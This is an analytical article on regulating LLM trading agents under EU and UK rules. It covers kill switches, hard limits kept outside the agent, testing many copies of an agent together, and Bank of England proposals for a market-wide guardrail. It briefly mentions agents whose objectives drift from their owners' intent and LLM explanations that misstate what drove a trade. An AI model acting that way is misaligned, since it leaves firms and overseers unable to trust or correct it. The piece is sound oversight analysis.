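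A firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, and to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each one. If an algorithm repeats its strategy more than a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated employee switches it back on. The firm must also be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading, and to manage the remaining orders and positions another way. It must test these arrangements every year. In the United States, the market access rule requires brokers to limit orders and exposure, though its details differ.

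RTS 7 requires venues to have their own kill function and to be able to suspend a member. They must also limit how many orders each member sends per second and monitor orders individually and in aggregate. This monitoring comes closest to addressing the problem of the 100 agents, but the limit applies to the number of orders, not their value, so a hundred members could each stay within it and together still sell more than buyers can absorb. ESMA, the European Securities and Markets Authority, has drafted a recast of RTS 7, and a European Commission document lists a separate new standard on circuit breakers.

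### How supervisors apply the rules to AI

The most detailed guidance on AI is ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). It draws on a pre-trade controls review that followed the Nordic flash crash of 2022, which coincided with Citigroup's mistaken sales. The briefing is not binding, and ESMA may update it as technology changes. Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, so the briefing mostly explains how existing duties apply.

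ESMA considers a firm to be engaged in algorithmic trading if a computer chooses an order's timing, price or quantity, even if a person approves the order before it goes out. The rules therefore cover an LLM agent that decides to sell 5,000 shares and then waits for a trader to click "approve". They do not cover software that only tells a trader about an opportunity, provided no algorithm executes the trade.

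A firm also can't shift its duties to the company that supplies its AI. ESMA expects firms to understand and control the algorithms they buy or rent, and to be able to suspend them without the supplier's consent. If one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, the executing firm is also responsible under RTS 6.

RTS 6 requires new tests after a substantial update, which ESMA defines as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behavior, risk or compliance. ESMA says firms should consider retesting after changes such as retraining a machine learning component, replacing a data feed or outside provider, or using the algorithm in a new market. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Under ESMA's definition, rewording an LLM agent's instructions could count as a substantial update, since the wording affects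 what the agent trades.

Citigroup used both hard blocks and soft blocks, which a trader can override. ESMA requires firms to have hard blocks but treats soft ones as optional. Traders must not be able to get around the hard blocks by splitting a large order into small ones. When an algorithm splits the order, ESMA expects the firm to check each piece and also compare the running total with the original order. Checking the total would have caught Knight's fault. Splitting an order also creates the shared-capacity problem on a small scale, but one firm sends all the pieces and can count them.

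Some firms use generative AI to produce trading signals that a conventional algorithm then turns into orders, often without human intervention. ESMA expects these firms to consider the risks of these signals when they set their limits. The firms must also be able to explain how AI affects the algorithm's decisions. That may be difficult with an LLM, because the explanation it generates for a trade may not describe what produced it.

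ESMA considers it good practice for firms to measure their market impact during the day and adjust their limits accordingly, where feasible. RTS 6 already requires firms to adjust their risk limits for changes in liquidity. Such adjustments might have slowed the 2010 sell program, but they cover only the impact a firm can detect from its own orders.

The EU's AI Act adds little for now because its strict obligations apply to high-risk uses of AI, and ESMA notes that algorithmic trading is not currently one of them. The list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review.

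In Britain, the FCA reviewed how ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, comply with RTS 6. The August 2025 findings introduced no new rules (Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*). Most of the firms understood their obligations well, but the FCA found shortcomings in governance, testing, deployment and surveillance for market abuse (Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*). In 2026 the FCA also reported weaknesses in algorithmic trading tests at individual wholesale banks (Grant Thornton's *Your guide to this week in regulation*). If specialist firms have trouble testing conventional algorithms, they are unlikely to find LLM agents easier to test.

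### Breeden's case for watching the whole system

At a European Central Bank forum on 30 June 2026, Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, made the clearest official argument for looking beyond individual firms. She said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She warned that agents could amplify volatility in a stressed market if they respond alike to the same prompts or triggers. She saw a greater danger if the agents' objectives drift from what their owners or the public want.

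In her view, authorities therefore have to ask both whether firms can use their models well and whether the financial system can "observe and contain their resulting behaviours". She considered it unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee every action an agent takes, and said more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability may be needed.

All 100 agents in the example can pass every check at their own firms, and only someone who sees their combined orders could tell that the total exceeds the market's capacity. To detect the danger before it appears in prices, an authority would also need to know which agents depend on the same model or respond to the same trigger.

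Breeden mentioned three options for containment that simulations could explore. Two of the three are to make markets resilient enough to cope with the agents and to build public policy goals into the agents' objectives. For instance, an agent might get a lower score for selling into a falling market. This penalty could reduce selling, but it could also hurt investors who need to sell, and a firm whose agent held back would lose money to competitors whose agents did not. The penalty also would not guarantee anything, because the agent would weigh the public goal against its other goals.

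The third option is a market-wide guardrail, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden asked whether such guardrails are needed but did not propose one. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* makes the idea sound further along than her speech does.

The timing is also open to debate. *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reported that members of Parliament had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach, which the Bank disputed. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had concluded on 1 April that firms were not yet using agentic AI in ways that posed a risk to the whole system, but that the risk could rise rapidly. This assessment is a stronger reason to start collecting data now than to install a new kill switch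 before anyone knows what should trigger it. Authorities can't reconstruct an agent's normal behavior after a crash if nobody recorded it.

Breeden also called for international cooperation, including through the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from many countries. In June 2026 the board began a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI.

### Objections to a guardrail for AI trading

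A guardrail aimed only at AI would have to identify AI orders. European firms must already know which algorithm produced each order, but the algorithm's name doesn't show which AI model influenced the order. If 50 firms' conventional algorithms trade on signals from the same LLM, their orders may look unrelated. A definition of AI that covered every algorithm would include most professional trading. If the guardrail stopped only orders labelled as AI, firms would have a reason to avoid the label.

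False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose faulty AI models cause a meltdown on one trading day in 1,000, and a detector catches 95 percent of these meltdowns but gives a false alarm on 1 percent of other days. Over 1,000 days, it would produce about ten false alarms and one true one. The detector would also have to distinguish a shared mistake from a shared response to real news, such as the pandemic news of March 2020, and that is hard to do within minutes.

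Stopping AI agents could also make a fall worse, because some of them may be buying. Suppose AI agents sell $80 million a minute and other traders sell $150 million, while buyers can absorb $200 million, of which AI market makers provide $120 million. Sales then exceed buying by $30 million a minute. Switching off all the agents would leave $150 million of sales and only $80 million of buying, which widens the gap to $70 million. Firms' automatic pauses had a similar effect in May 2010.

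Restarting agents might be harder than stopping them. Under RTS 6, a designated employee can re-enable a firm's own algorithm. But if the fault lies in a model that many firms rent, the firms may not know whether the model's supplier has fixed it, and the supplier may not know what positions the agents hold. The supplier, the firms and the venues would probably all need to be involved in the decision, with one authority in charge. Restarting all the agents at once would also be unwise, since they might respond to the same trigger again. They could return in groups, with a low shared limit at first.

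A halt that applies to everyone avoids the first and third of these problems, because it doesn't need to identify AI orders and it stops buying and selling together. Exchanges already have such halts. An AI-specific switch makes more sense for a known fault in a particular model. Even then, authorities would need a list of the agents that use that model and an estimate of how much buying those agents provide.

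### Design lessons from market failures

Several market failures suggest safeguards for AI agents. European law already requires some of these safeguards, at least in part. The last column contains inferences from the market cases that go further than the law requires.

| Safeguard | Market case | Existing European duty | Inference for AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| State assumptions and monitor them | Flash crash, 2010 | Monitor for disorderly trading; adjust risk limits for liquidity | State the market capacity that the certificate assumes, and restrict the agent if capacity falls below it |
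| Let approval expire after a change | Knight, 2012 | Review material changes; retest after substantial updates | End approval automatically when the model, instructions or data source change |
| Test many copies together | Flash crash, 2010 | Test each algorithm against disorderly conditions | State how many copies the simulated market could tolerate |
| Keep limits outside the agent | Citigroup, 2022 | Automatic blocks on order price, value and size | Run the limits in separate software with separate data |
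| Plan how to close positions | Knight, 2012 | Orderly shutdown; another way to manage positions | Coordinate the plans of agents likely to stop together |

A monitor can fail by tracking the wrong quantity. In 2010, high trading volume was a misleading guide to how much the market could absorb from the sell program. The number of orders waiting in the book would have been a better guide, though false orders can distort it. A monitor's response can also do harm, because if every agent stopped trading when liquidity fell, the buyers would leave too. Tightening only the limit on orders that push the price further in its current direction would be safer.

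Approval can expire after a change only if the firm knows about the change. A firm that rents an LLM could require its supplier to keep a fixed version available and to give notice before withdrawing it. Returning to an earlier version can also be unsafe, as Knight's attempted fix showed, so an earlier model should need fresh approval if the instructions, data or market have changed since the firm last used it.

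Tests with many copies of an agent should start with one and add more until the simulated market becomes disorderly. The copies should sometimes receive the same false information, since correlated mistakes do the most harm. If the market stays orderly with 30 copies but not with 40, the certificate can state a limit of 30. Someone then has to count the copies in use across all firms. The model's supplier might know how many customers it has, but not how much each of them trades. Different models can also behave alike, so a count of one model's copies may miss other agents that act the same way.

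An LLM can misread or ignore an instruction such as "never sell more than $5 million a minute", so the instruction is not a hard limit. ESMA suggests writing hard blocks into the algorithm where possible, which works for conventional code. With an LLM, the equivalent is ordinary software that checks each order after the model produces it. For clients who trade directly through a firm's connection to an exchange, the European Commission already requires orders to pass through controls that only that firm can change. At Citigroup, one missing price feed weakened two safeguards at once, so the limit should have its own source of data. If that data is missing, the software should reject the order instead of guessing a price.

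A plan for closing positions can fail in the same way as a limit on orders. Suppose a fault stops all 100 agents, each holding $30 million of shares, and each firm plans to sell its holdings evenly over five minutes. Each plan adds only $6 million of sales a minute to a market that can absorb $200 million a minute, but together they add $600 million. With a shared limit of $200 million a minute, the sales would take at least 15 minutes, and longer if other traders were selling too. Firms would need enough capital to bear losses during that time, and a way to trade that doesn't rely on the faulty agents.
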